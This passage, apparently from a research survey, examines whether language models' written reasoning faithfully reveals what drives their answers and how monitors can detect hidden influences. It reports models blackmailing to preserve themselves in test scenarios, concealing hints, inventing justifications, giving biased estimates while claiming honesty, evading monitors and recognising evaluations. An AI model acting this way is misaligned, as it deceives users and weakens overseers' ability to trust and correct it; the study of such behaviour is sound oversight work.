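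Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning helped in ways a reader couldn't see. They replaced it with rows of dots to check whether the model merely benefited from extra computing time, and accuracy did not rise. In a second test, they had a model paraphrase the reasoning, which would destroy any message hidden in the choice of words. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost every task, so the improvement from reasoning probably came from its ordinary meaning.

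Larger models relied on their reasoning less. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. The same was true of addition problems, and within each model, reasoning mattered less for easier sums. A likely explanation is that a model has less use for the written steps when it can already answer without them. A model can also refuse without a label, yet the refusal token still had an effect, perhaps because Jain and colleagues had trained the model to use it.

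A more sensitive truncation score uses the probability of the answer, so it can register a change even when the model still picks the same option. For step i of the reasoning r, with question q and answer a, *LIFT* (2025) defines it as

log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

If the answer has a probability of 80% after the full reasoning and 20% after the first two sentences, the score for the third sentence is log 4, or about 1.39. This score measures the combined effect of the third sentence and everything after it, so it can't be used to identify a single decisive step.

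Lanham and colleagues point out that they had no independent way to observe how the model reached its answer. Each of their tests can rule out one way for reasoning to be unfaithful, but passing all of them would not prove that the reasoning is faithful. A model that follows a false number in its own reasoning is using the text, but it could still have left out the consideration that led it to that line of reasoning.

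### Sentences the model would not have written

Editing a step changes its content, but it can also make the text unlike what the model would normally write. Suppose a researcher writes a sentence of doubt into a confident chain of thought and the model still reaches the same conclusion. Doubt may have no effect on this model, or the model may have ignored the sentence as an error. *LIFT* uses truncation as an independent check because cutting text adds nothing unnatural.

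*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) deals with the problem by having the model write the replacement. The researchers keep the reasoning up to a chosen point and have the model write the next sentence many times. The model chooses its words partly at random, so the sentences differ, and some may express doubt. A program finds those by comparing each sentence's meaning with a target. The model then completes its reasoning from each one, and the researchers count how often it reaches each outcome.

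Let r be the reasoning so far, s the next sentence and A the outcome. The model draws s from P(s | r), and the researchers compare P(A | r, s) for sentences with different meanings. Every s is a sentence the model might have written after r, so a weak effect can't be due to inserting text the model wouldn't have produced. Since r is identical in every run, earlier reasoning can't explain a difference in outcome. The same logic makes repeated runs useful for an assistant that picks its labels partly at random.

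Macar and colleagues applied the method to test scenarios in which models sometimes threaten to expose private information. They inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Sentences written by hand, by other models, or by the same model in other contexts had effects close to zero. Sentences the model had written for that exact point had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the behaviour.

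The immediate reactions were more alike. In the blackmail scenario, 65% of handwritten insertions changed the plan in the text just after them, compared with 67% of the model's own sentences. The model may have often taken up a handwritten objection briefly and then returned to its earlier course. The comparison is also imperfect because a sentence of doubt that arises naturally may include a specific reason for the doubt, which could explain part of its greater effect.

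Removing a sentence is harder than adding one, because the model may express the same idea again later. Macar and colleagues resampled until the idea no longer reappeared, and called the number of attempts resilience. They tested four reasoning models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. For each model, they used 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail, with 100 continuations for every sentence.

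Sentences about self-preservation, which seem to reveal a model's motive, were the easiest to remove. They disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed what the models did. The outcomes with and without them differed by about 0.001 to 0.003 on a scale where 0 means no change. (In a choice between two outcomes, a shift from 50% to 54% would score about 0.003.) Sentences that set out a plan had larger effects and were harder to remove.

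Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation sentences are rationalisations. This fits the evidence, but removing a sentence doesn't remove everything that led the model to write it. If the scenario made the model protect its own survival, that influence could continue through the rest of the text even if the model never stated it. The sentence could therefore still be a warning sign for a monitor, although it would be wrong to treat it as the cause of the blackmail.

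Written reasoning can also pass on a bias without mentioning its source. Macar and colleagues took a model's reasoning on 40 multiple-choice questions where it had seen a misleading hint but never mentioned it. They copied the first part of this reasoning into the same question without the hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The reasoning therefore helped produce the answer, but a reader could not have learned from it where the bias came from. A one-word label is too short for a bias to build up this way.

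The objection to handwritten text also applies to labels, but less strongly. The model is familiar with every word on a fixed list, but not necessarily in front of every request. If the phone company's engineer puts "answer" in front of a request that the assistant would refuse 999 times in 1,000, she creates a combination the assistant almost never produces. The lowered threshold of Jain and colleagues largely avoids this problem, since it adds a refusal token only where the model already gave that token more than a 10% chance. When the model is more certain of its label, an engineer would have to either insert an unnatural replacement or wait a very long time for the model to produce a different label itself.

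### What the internal state contains

A label might come too late to affect the reply if the model's behaviour is already determined when it writes the label. Researchers often look for signs of this with a probe, a small classifier they train on a model's internal activity.

To build one for the support assistant, the engineer would run thousands of requests and record the activity of one layer just before each label, as a list of numbers h. She would also note whether each reply turned out to be a refusal. She could then fit weights w and a constant b so that

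p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

is close to 1 before refusals and close to 0 before other replies. If the probe also works on new requests, h contains information that predicts a refusal before the assistant has written anything.

Researchers have used probes this way on reasoning models. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) describes an experiment in which Boppana and colleagues (2026) found that models often commit to an answer early and then keep writing reasoning that has little to do with reaching it. Young also cites Ye and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning has less and less influence on the answer after about 70 to 85% of its length. The two results are compatible, but the first concerns what a probe can predict and the second concerns how much the reasoning influences the answer.

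A probe can't show what caused the reply. It might succeed because h records the topic of the request, and the assistant usually refuses requests about strangers' call records. The assistant may not use that part of h when it decides. In Sun and colleagues' models without the extra training, for example, units identified the topic of an encyclopaedia entry 99% of the time, but setting those units determined the topic of new text only 21% of the time.

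Later text can still affect the answer even when an early prediction of that answer is accurate. A model may have a likely answer after two sentences and still change it if the third exposes a mistake. The effect of truncating the reasoning also varies with the task. On the algebra problems of Lanham and colleagues, answers from truncated reasoning rarely matched the final one until the last two steps, while on easy science questions they seldom changed. Similarly, an assistant could be likely to refuse before it writes the label "refuse" and still depend on that label to carry out the refusal.

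Changing a model's internal state comes closer to a causal test. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, gave school arithmetic problems to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model answered once with reasoning and once without. They then copied the internal state at a single token of the reasoning into the run without reasoning and let the model continue, a procedure called activation patching.

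Llama solved 8.7% of the problems without reasoning and 84.6% with it. At least one patch led Llama to the correct answer on 99.5% of the problems, including many where its own reasoning had reached a wrong answer. For Qwen, at least one patch worked on 99.7%.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because a problem counts as a success if just one of many attempts works. Mehrafarin and colleagues tried every token of the reasoning in about half the layers. For a chain of 150 tokens in a model with 32 layers, that is about 2,400 attempts per problem. Most patches failed, and in Llama the success rate ranged from about 18% to 33% depending on the layer. When the researchers replaced the states behind successful patches with random numbers of the same overall size, 20.7% still led to the correct answer, so simply disturbing the model explains some of the successes but not most.

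Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that individual states can hold enough information to solve the problem, but a successful patch may sometimes have switched the model into working step by step, so that it solved the problem afresh. Patches from verbs worked about 42% of the time in Llama, while patches from the numbers in a calculation worked about 13%. Patches from ordinary words also tended to make the model write out its reasoning, while those from mathematical symbols tended to produce short, wrong answers. Random numbers are a poor control for the possibility that a patch triggers step-by-step work, since they don't carry an instruction to reason.

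A model's internal state can also influence its visible steps. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) recorded the average activity of three DeepSeek-R1 models around passages where the models abandoned one approach and tried another. They then subtracted the overall average, which left a direction associated with changing course. Adding this direction during 50 new tasks made the models change course more often, and subtracting it made them do so less often. The same method could adjust expressions of uncertainty.

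Someone with access to a model's activity can use this to alter its visible reasoning without editing the text. A reader who saw fewer expressions of doubt might conclude that the model had become more certain of its answer. The experiment measured how often the text expressed doubt, not whether the model's answers became more reliable.

### Control through the visible step

An operator can use several of these interventions to change a model's behaviour. Tuning the threshold for a refusal token takes little computation. Jain and colleagues tried different thresholds by having the model produce only the first token of each reply, without generating or judging the rest, and chose the settings that best separated requests to refuse from requests to answer. Adjusting two categories this way raised the model's score on a combined measure of correct and mistaken refusals from 0.935 to 0.946 without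 retraining.

Controlling a model through its reasoning text takes more work. The results of Macar and colleagues suggest that pasting the same cautionary sentence into every chain of thought would do little. The operator would get a stronger effect by generating several continuations, choosing one that raises the concern in the model's own words, and letting the model go on from there. This benign use of write access made threats much less common in their scenarios. But each intervention requires extra computation, and the operator has to choose where in the reasoning to step in.

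The same controls work for harmful purposes. Sun and colleagues' chatbot has a unit that makes its replies harmless and another that makes them toxic. An operator can use the refusal threshold to block risky requests or to let more of them through. Jain and colleagues recognise that a user who could insert the respond token would gain some of this control, but they assume that a company offering the model as an online service would prevent users from inserting it.

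## Whether the visible steps reveal what influenced the reply

A chain of thought can push a model towards an answer without mentioning what influenced the reasoning. Macar and colleagues saw this with misleading hints. They point out that a hint could cause an obvious error, change how the model frames the question at the start, or add a slight bias that builds up gradually and that a reader would have trouble spotting. But a customer who wants to know why the phone company's assistant refused her refund needs the text to identify the influence, and so does an overseer looking for influences the company wouldn't approve of.

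### The hint test

Most of the evidence comes from experiments that introduce an influence and check whether the model mentions it. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to an option it didn't choose, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and a second model usually checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. If the model doesn't switch, the researcher excludes the question because there is no influence to disclose.

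Suppose she asks 200 questions. The hint moves the answer on 60 of them, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 15 of those 60. The disclosure rate is

15 / 60 = 25%

The rate excludes the 140 questions on which the hint failed. A rate of 25% therefore means that when this kind of hint changes the answer, a reader of the reasoning will usually not find out that it did. It doesn't mean that three-quarters of the model's reasoning is misleading.

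Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced tests of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they showed that cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert regularly changed models' answers, although the chains of thought never mentioned the cues. Those models had no special training in reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two models with such training, using six types of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was typically longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space is an unlikely explanation for the omissions.

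### Twelve open-weight models

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and run. They came from nine developers and had between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters. The 498 questions came from two standard sets, one covering 57 academic subjects and the other graduate-level science. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs.

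All six hints for a question pointed to the same wrong option. One hint changed only the order of the options and rarely changed the answer. The other five added text and changed the answer in 10,276 cases. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Neither model size nor reasoning length predicted the rate well.

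Young also used a second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models. It gave a higher overall rate, 82.6%, and very different rates for some hints.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
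| A professor favours this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this option as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion shows where the difference comes from. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint, while a phrase such as "the professor said" was enough to pass the search. In many cases, the reasoning probably mentioned the professor without giving the opinion as a reason for the answer, so a reader would not know that the opinion had changed the answer.

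Young suggests that models readily discuss rule-breaking, perhaps because their training encourages them to flag it, but are less ready to admit that they deferred to someone. The first column fits this interpretation, but the second doesn't, because there models acknowledge the professor's opinion more often than any other hint.

Young also describes the ranking of the models as stable across the two methods, but this is hard to reconcile with the results. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and first with the other method, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think drops from third to ninth. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with Claude Sonnet 4, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found for it. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge counted more as an acknowledgement, and that the model itself may have changed. Readers can therefore learn little about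 a model from its disclosure rate unless they also know the exact hint and the exact question put to the judge.

How often a model acknowledges a hint may also depend on whether the hint is helpful. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers (2025) in which DeepSeek-R1, solving logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that holds more widely, models acknowledge correct hints less often than tests with misleading hints suggest.

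### What a user misses when only the answer is on screen

In the companion paper *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young took 10,506 cases in which the same 12 models had chosen the hinted option and searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words related to the hint.

| Where words connected with the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
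| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

The reasoning mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases, and the answer mentioned it in about 33%. *Lie to Me* reports averages across the models of about 87.5% and 28.6%. So when the reasoning mentions the hint, a user who sees only the answer misses it 63% of the time.

Mentions of the hint appeared only in the reasoning in 19.6% of cases for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. For GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its 819 answers.

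Young read more than 60 cases and found that, in the models with the largest gaps, the answer was most often a single letter, which leaves no room for an acknowledgement. The zero for GPT-OSS-120B may therefore reflect the format of its answers more than any tendency to hide things.

Other cases are harder to excuse. When DeepSeek-R1 answered a question about diabetic patients and urinary catheters, its reasoning included a medical argument for one option. It then chose the hinted option and justified it with a physiological mechanism that had not appeared in the reasoning. Someone reading only the answer would have seen a made-up medical explanation and no sign that a hint had determined the choice. Young also found reasoning from GPT-OSS-120B that included a plan to leave a point out of its explanation.

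The 88% is probably too high because Young's word lists included "source", "evaluation" and "pattern", which can appear for unrelated reasons in thousands of words of reasoning but are less likely to appear by chance in a short answer. But the search also missed paraphrases in both the reasoning and the answers. Some answers were incomplete because the model reached its length limit, which could account for up to about 3 points of the 55.4%.

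In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) independently found a gap in the same direction, with replies often disclosing less than the reasoning did. They studied a different kind of influence and used a judge model instead of word lists.

A model can disclose an influence and still follow it. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the models in Young's study that were more open about what influenced their answers, and it followed the professor's wrong suggestion on 328 of 498 questions. Its users could at least see that they were getting the professor's opinion and not the model's own analysis.

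### Leaving something out and hiding it

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating every unmentioned hint as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. A network's computation is spread over a huge number of internal values, so any account of it in sentences has to leave things out. The account can be accurate even if it omits the hint.

They first ran the ordinary hint test on three small models, and at least 80% of the chains of thought failed in every setting. They then replaced each failed chain with an ellipsis, which in many settings changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and in up to 60%. In another test of the failed chains, they retrained the model to unlearn individual steps. For one of the Llama models, at least half of the chains they could test this way contained a step that mattered to the answer.

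Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question 128 times. They reasoned that if a model leaves out the hint only because its account is incomplete, some attempts should mention it. With a professor's opinion as the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B but below 50% for the two Llama models. With hints in metadata or visual markings, extra attempts made little difference.

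Part of that rise comes from the arithmetic. If a model mentions the hint with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one mention in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each reply has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 independent replies mentions it is already 89%. Someone who reads a single reply still has only a 13% chance of learning about the hint. The result suggests that models can put some influences into words but almost never do so with others.

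Their best evidence separates two routes from the hint to the answer. Let x be the question and xₕ the question with the hint, let c and cₕ be the reasoning the model writes in each case, and let p be the probability of the hinted answer. Averaged over many questions,

direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

The direct effect is measured by adding the hint while keeping the old reasoning. The indirect effect is measured by removing the hint while keeping the reasoning the model wrote under its influence. Zaman and Srivastava used only reasoning that didn't mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The reasoning therefore helped produce the answers and was not just a justification added afterwards.

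One weakness is the judge that decided whether the reasoning mentioned a hint. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the ellipsis and unlearning tests on reasoning that contained none of the hint's own words and reached the same conclusions.

There is a good case that an omission doesn't prove concealment. But if an angry tone makes a phone company's assistant refuse more refunds and its reasoning never mentions tone, the company can't learn about that influence from the reasoning, whether or not the omission was deliberate.

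The more useful reply to the hint tests is that an overseer rarely needs a full account. Young cites Von Arx, Deng and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, who argue that reasoning can be informative even when it is unfaithful. A monitor checking for one kind of misbehaviour needs only the facts relevant to it.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues point out that explaining a complex diagnosis may take thousands of tokens, while stating that a user's suggestion affected the answer may take one sentence. When they trained models to reason more briefly, faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, but a monitor could usually still tell from the reasoning when a user's views or a misleading medical remark had changed the answer. Monitorability fell mainly in models whose reasoning had become far shorter.

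Much of the loss of faithfulness came from erratic answers rather than missing information. Before the training, one model predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for almost nobody else, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. Afterwards, it also predicted diabetes about half the time for patients in the range below and a quarter of the time for those with normal glucose. The reasoning still presented raised glucose as the main risk, but the answers no longer followed it reliably. The faithfulness score on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8% because even a good explanation could not make such answers predictable.

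### Measuring what a monitor can catch

Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI built a large set of tests around this narrower aim in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025). Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) explain in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* that the three kinds of test correspond to influence, process and outcome. The intervention tests, which cover influence, change the input much as a hint test does. The outcome tests include spotting reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

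A monitor that flags every reply never misses anything, and one that flags nothing never makes a false accusation. The score has to penalise both. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives its basic form as the share of real cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. For intervention tests, Duzan and Cooper Stickland use the fuller version

score = TPR × √(TNR₁ × TNR₀)

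TPR is the share of influenced replies that the monitor flags. TNR₁ is the share it clears of replies that a hint didn't change, and TNR₀ is the share it clears of replies given without a hint. A monitor with a TPR of 80%, a TNR₁ of 90% and a TNR₀ of 95% scores 0.80 × √(0.90 × 0.95), or about 0.74. One that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and one that flags half of the replies at random scores 0.25. According to Duzan and Cooper Stickland, the models that Guan and colleagues tested scored roughly 0.7 to 0.8 overall.

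The first term can overstate how well the monitor works. Some replies match the hint by coincidence, and the score adjusts for this, but *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) shows that the adjusted figure is only an upper limit on the share of influenced replies that the monitor catches. Suppose 100 replies match the hint, 20 of them would have matched anyway, and the monitor flags 50. If all 50 flags fall on the 80 influenced replies, the monitor has caught 62.5% of them. If 20 of the flags fall on the coincidental matches, it has caught 30 of the 80, or 37.5%. The score uses 62.5% in either case, and more data may not show which figure is closer to the truth.

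Someone choosing what to log needs to know how much the reasoning adds to a record of the model's actions. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on reward hacking, and Duzan and Cooper Stickland report that monitors that read the reasoning did better than those given only the actions. This makes sense where an action is ambiguous. A change to test code could be a repair or a way to cheat, and the reasoning may show which. The reasoning adds little where the reply alone is enough to tell, as Li and colleagues found when a rule based on the final answer matched their monitor.

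### Reasoning that a model has to write down

*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect monitoring to work better on hard tasks. It starts from the point that a model has to work through sufficiently hard calculations in its written text. A model can easily leave out a one-line influence, but disguising a calculation is much harder because the disguised text still has to work as a calculation.

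Duzan and Cooper Stickland summarise two findings by Emmons and colleagues. Models instructed to evade a monitor succeeded only if they received detailed strategies or many attempts. When a planted influence could affect the answer only through several steps of arithmetic, every influenced reply included the influence in its reasoning.

The visible steps are more likely to reveal some influences than others. If the phone company's assistant has to work out from six invoices and a refund rule whether a customer paid twice, it may need to write out the dates and amounts, which a monitor can then check. But it can react to the customer's angry tone without writing anything down. Monitoring should therefore work best for long chains of planning or calculation and worst for simple biases.

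### Influences that nobody states outright

Duzan and Cooper Stickland tested how well monitors detect such biases. They took irrelevant details that changed the replies of seven reasoning models and presented each detail in two ways. The implicit version included the detail as background, usually in a passing remark. The explicit version told the model to act on the detail but not mention it. They counted how often a monitor based on GPT-5 detected the influence when the reply had changed. For some tasks, they also tried a well-meant system prompt, of the kind a company might write, that told the model to concentrate on relevant factors.

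| Task | Explicit | Implicit | Implicit, with the instruction to concentrate on relevant factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two everyday options | 62% | 16% | 5% |
| Rating poems, essays, job applicants and patients | 68% | 57% | 25% |
| Hard exam questions, with a pattern in the example answers | 60% | 19% | not tested |
| Choosing a software library for a program | 94% | 93% | 57% |

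When the prompt told the models not to mention the detail, their reasoning often repeated the instruction, and the monitor detected it. When there was no instruction to repeat, the monitor missed more than 80% of the cases on two of the four tasks. On the exam questions, much of what it caught came from one model, Grok 3 Mini. The monitor detected the pattern in 75% of Grok's changed answers and in about 5% of those from the other six models.

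On the measure used by Guan and colleagues, the implicit versions of the four tasks score 0.16, 0.49, 0.18 and 0.81. Only the programming task reaches the level of the OpenAI tests.

The comparison exaggerates the difference for the ratings. In the explicit version, the monitor also flagged many replies that hadn't changed, because the reasoning mentioned the instruction even when the model didn't follow it. With the score adjusted for these false alarms, the two versions of the rating task are almost equal (0.50 and 0.49). The gap remains large for everyday choices (0.49 and 0.16) and exam questions (0.52 and 0.18).

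A poor monitor doesn't explain the misses. The monitor was given the exact detail to look for, which made its task easier than that of most real monitors. Duzan and Cooper Stickland also tried two other judge models and two other sets of instructions. At least one of the five monitors flagged only 27% of the implicit influences on everyday choices and 21% of those on exam questions. On a sample of 120 cases, a human reader agreed with the main monitor 88% of the time. For the three Claude models, the monitor could read only a summary of the reasoning, which may have omitted some mentions, but most of the other models did little better.

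The last column of the table should worry companies most, because developers tell models to ignore irrelevant details in order to make them fairer. For everyday choices, this instruction barely reduced how often the detail changed the model's choice, but it removed most of the remaining signs of the influence. On other tasks, the model often mentioned the detail in its reasoning and dismissed it, even though its reply had still changed. If the phone company told its assistant to disregard tone, its log might contain many assurances that tone played no part, while angry customers still got fewer refunds.

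Duzan and Cooper Stickland also tested the argument from necessity. They took facts about a company's conduct that had influenced everyday choices, broke each one into a chain of ownership links, and scattered the links among other facts, so that the model had to trace them to see which option was affected. The monitor's detection rate on these facts rose from 12% to 51%. For Claude Opus 4.5 it rose from 6% to 76%, but for Grok 3 Mini only from 31% to 33%.

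This supports the argument of Emmons and colleagues, although the monitor still missed about half of the cases, whereas they had found no cases for a monitor to miss. The protection could also weaken if later models can do more internally, because fewer tasks would then force the relevant steps into the text. In the weaker models that Duzan and Cooper Stickland checked, a chain of six links was enough to make written reasoning necessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 could follow six links without writing anything, and their accuracy dropped sharply only when chains reached 15 links.

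### A bias from the model's own values

Planted hints are becoming less useful as a test, because recent models often ignore them. Betley and colleagues looked instead for influences from a model's own values, by which they mean general preferences such as favouring morally good outcomes or the company that made the model.

In one task, a user asked a model for the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that a good cause would receive a donation if the estimate was above a certain number, and a bad cause would receive it otherwise. In a second version, the good cause benefited from a low estimate. The number of spots is the same either way, so any consistent difference between the estimates is a bias.

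Most models showed some bias. Claude models often adjusted their figures until they helped the good cause, while repeatedly writing that their estimates were honest. In one example, a figure below 40 million would help the good cause, and Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning went from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million. Qwen models more often wrote openly that they were aiming for the good donation.

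The reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 contains both a false assurance and the evidence against it. A user who believes the assurance is worse off than one who reads no reasoning, but a careful reader can see five estimates moving in a convenient direction.

A more realistic task was to estimate the probability that the boom in AI investment would collapse. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when the user was considering OpenAI. They often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely admitted that it had affected their estimate. Betley and colleagues warn against using their tasks to rank developers, because they designed most of the tasks by testing them on Claude models and because a model without a preference has no bias to disclose.

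### Hint tests for short labels

All of these experiments examined free text, and their percentages don't apply to stage labels, which are too short to pass an ordinary hint test.

A fairer test would give the assistant a label for the influence, such as "following the customer's suggestion". Such a label could in principle replace the single sentence that Lewis-Lim and colleagues have in mind and still give a monitor the fact it needs. But the designer would have to anticipate the influence, and the assistant would have to choose the label when it applied. The results on implicit influence suggest that whether it did so would depend heavily on the task, since the monitor found signs of the influence in 93% of changed software choices but only 16% of changed everyday choices.

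Comparing labels can still reveal an influence that no label mentions. Betley and colleagues found the bias in the giraffe estimates by comparing replies to two versions of a question, and the phone company could do the same with its log. Suppose it writes 200 refund requests, each in a polite and an angry version, and the assistant labels 40 of the polite ones and 64 of the angry ones "refuse". The angry tone has then raised the share of "refuse" labels by 12 percentage points. The company can discover this by counting labels, without interpreting the assistant's reasoning, but it will find only the influences it thinks to test.

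## Whether models write differently when they know who is reading

The phone company could run the same kind of comparison by sending the same refund requests to the same assistant and changing only what it tells the assistant about who sees its labels. Suppose the assistant uses the label "refuse" less often when told that customers can see it. Either it is refusing fewer requests, which means the announcement has changed the company's decisions, or some labels no longer match the replies, which makes them a worse guide to those decisions.

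### Silent and announced logs

Keeping a log can't change a model's reply if nothing in the model's input reveals it. The model computes the probability of each possible output from the text in front of it. Let x be all of that text. If the company starts saving labels and adds nothing to x, then P(l | x) and P(y | x, l) stay exactly the same. An announcement does add something. If a is the text of the announcement, its effect on how often the assistant chooses label l is

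P(l | x, a) − P(l | x)

Telling a model that it is being logged affects its writing in the same way whether or not the company keeps a log. Researchers can therefore study announced logging without storing anything for an overseer. They would learn nothing about its behaviour by switching a log on and off without telling the model.

A model may find out that it is being monitored, because when a monitor blocks an action, the block becomes part of the text the model continues. Jalilifard, Raimundo and Rocha (2026), in *Opening the Box Changes the Cat*, found that models inferred from such interventions that something was reading their reasoning in 0 to 25% of episodes, depending on the model and the situation. A model can also learn about monitoring during training. When Haskins, Chughtai and Engels trained models on documents about the monitoring of their reasoning, the rate of undetected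 deception by gpt-oss-120b on one task rose from 1.7% to 25.7%.

A model may write as if someone were testing it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test based on 54,218 past coding tasks by the company's own staff. OpenAI removed the last turn of each conversation and had GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, write a new one. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In test scenarios designed by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, the figure for Astra was 41.1% at one of the highest effort settings.

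An experiment that tests the effect of telling a model someone is reading can underestimate how much a reader matters, because the model may already write as if someone is watching in some conversations without the notice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model mentions a hint 40% of the time when it writes as if someone is watching and 20% of the time otherwise. If it writes as if someone is watching in half of the conversations without a notice, it will mention the hint in 30% of them. A notice that always makes it write this way then raises the rate by only 10 points, although the real difference is 20 points.

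Young found that models often mentioned a hint in their reasoning but left it out of their answer in the same reply. This doesn't show that the reader caused the difference, because reasoning and answers differ in purpose and format as well as in who usually reads them. To isolate the effect of the reader, an experiment has to keep the type of text the same and change only what the model is told about who will read it.

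### Telling a model about the log

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested a monitoring notice on 11 models. The models answered multiple-choice questions that contained a hint pointing to a wrong option. In one condition, Mehta told the models only to think step by step. In another, Mehta also told them that researchers were monitoring and logging their reasoning.

The models mentioned the hint in 394 of 1,908 trials without the notice (20.7%) and in 417 of 1,911 trials with it (21.8%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 1.5 percentage points to a rise of about 3.7.

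These rates are not comparable with the disclosure rates from the earlier hint tests. Mehta counted every trial, including those where the hint did not change the answer, and there is less reason to discuss a hint that made no difference. The search also counted common words such as "notice" and "observe" as mentions, and nobody checked a sample by hand.

Some models changed more than the average suggests. Claude Opus 4 mentioned the hint in 7.0% of trials without the notice and 15.0% with it, and GLM-4.7 rose from 3.3% to 9.6%. Kimi K2 Thinking fell from 29.2% to 25.0%. Each model had at most about 200 trials in each condition, so chance could explain most of these changes. The two rises would be unlikely by chance if they were the only comparisons.

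The notice also asked the models to make their reasoning reflect how they really reached the answer, which makes the result harder to interpret. The request should have encouraged openness, so the lack of a clear rise is surprising. But if monitoring made the models less open and the request made them more open, the two effects could have cancelled out.

Mehta then compared five wordings on a smaller set of models, with 220 trials for each.

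| What the models learned from the notice | Trials in which they mentioned the hint |
|---|---|
| Researchers monitor and log the reasoning | 33.2% |
| A safety researcher will review it | 30.5% |
| Transparent reasoning earns higher ratings | 37.3% |
| The system will flag hidden influences | 39.1% |
| All of the above | 39.5% |

Mehta recommends considering notices about consequences, which gave two of the three highest rates. The best wording beat the basic one by 6.3 points, but the margin of error on that difference is about 9 points. If the gain is real, it probably comes from the promised reward or penalty, since naming a human reader did not help.

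A direct order had a much larger effect. When Mehta told the models to look for hints and report them, they mentioned the hint in every trial of the main experiment. But they also reported hints in 150 of 220 trials (68.2%) that contained none. In another comparison, the order reduced correct answers from 43.6% to 27.7% and raised answers that followed the misleading hint from 29.5% to 53.2%. The questions differed between conditions, which may account for part of these changes.

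The phone company could have the same problem with a label such as "following the customer's suggestion". If the company's instructions emphasise suggestions, the assistant may write that label whether or not a suggestion affected the reply. Staff would then see more disclosures in the log but have less reason to trust each one.

When asked afterwards, models said they had noticed the hint in more than 99% of cases, and Mehta concludes from this that they leave hints out deliberately. Their answers are weak evidence of intent, because the hint was still in the conversation when Mehta asked, and a model could find it then without having used it before. The question also invited the answer "yes", as Mehta acknowledges.

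### How well models can shape their reasoning

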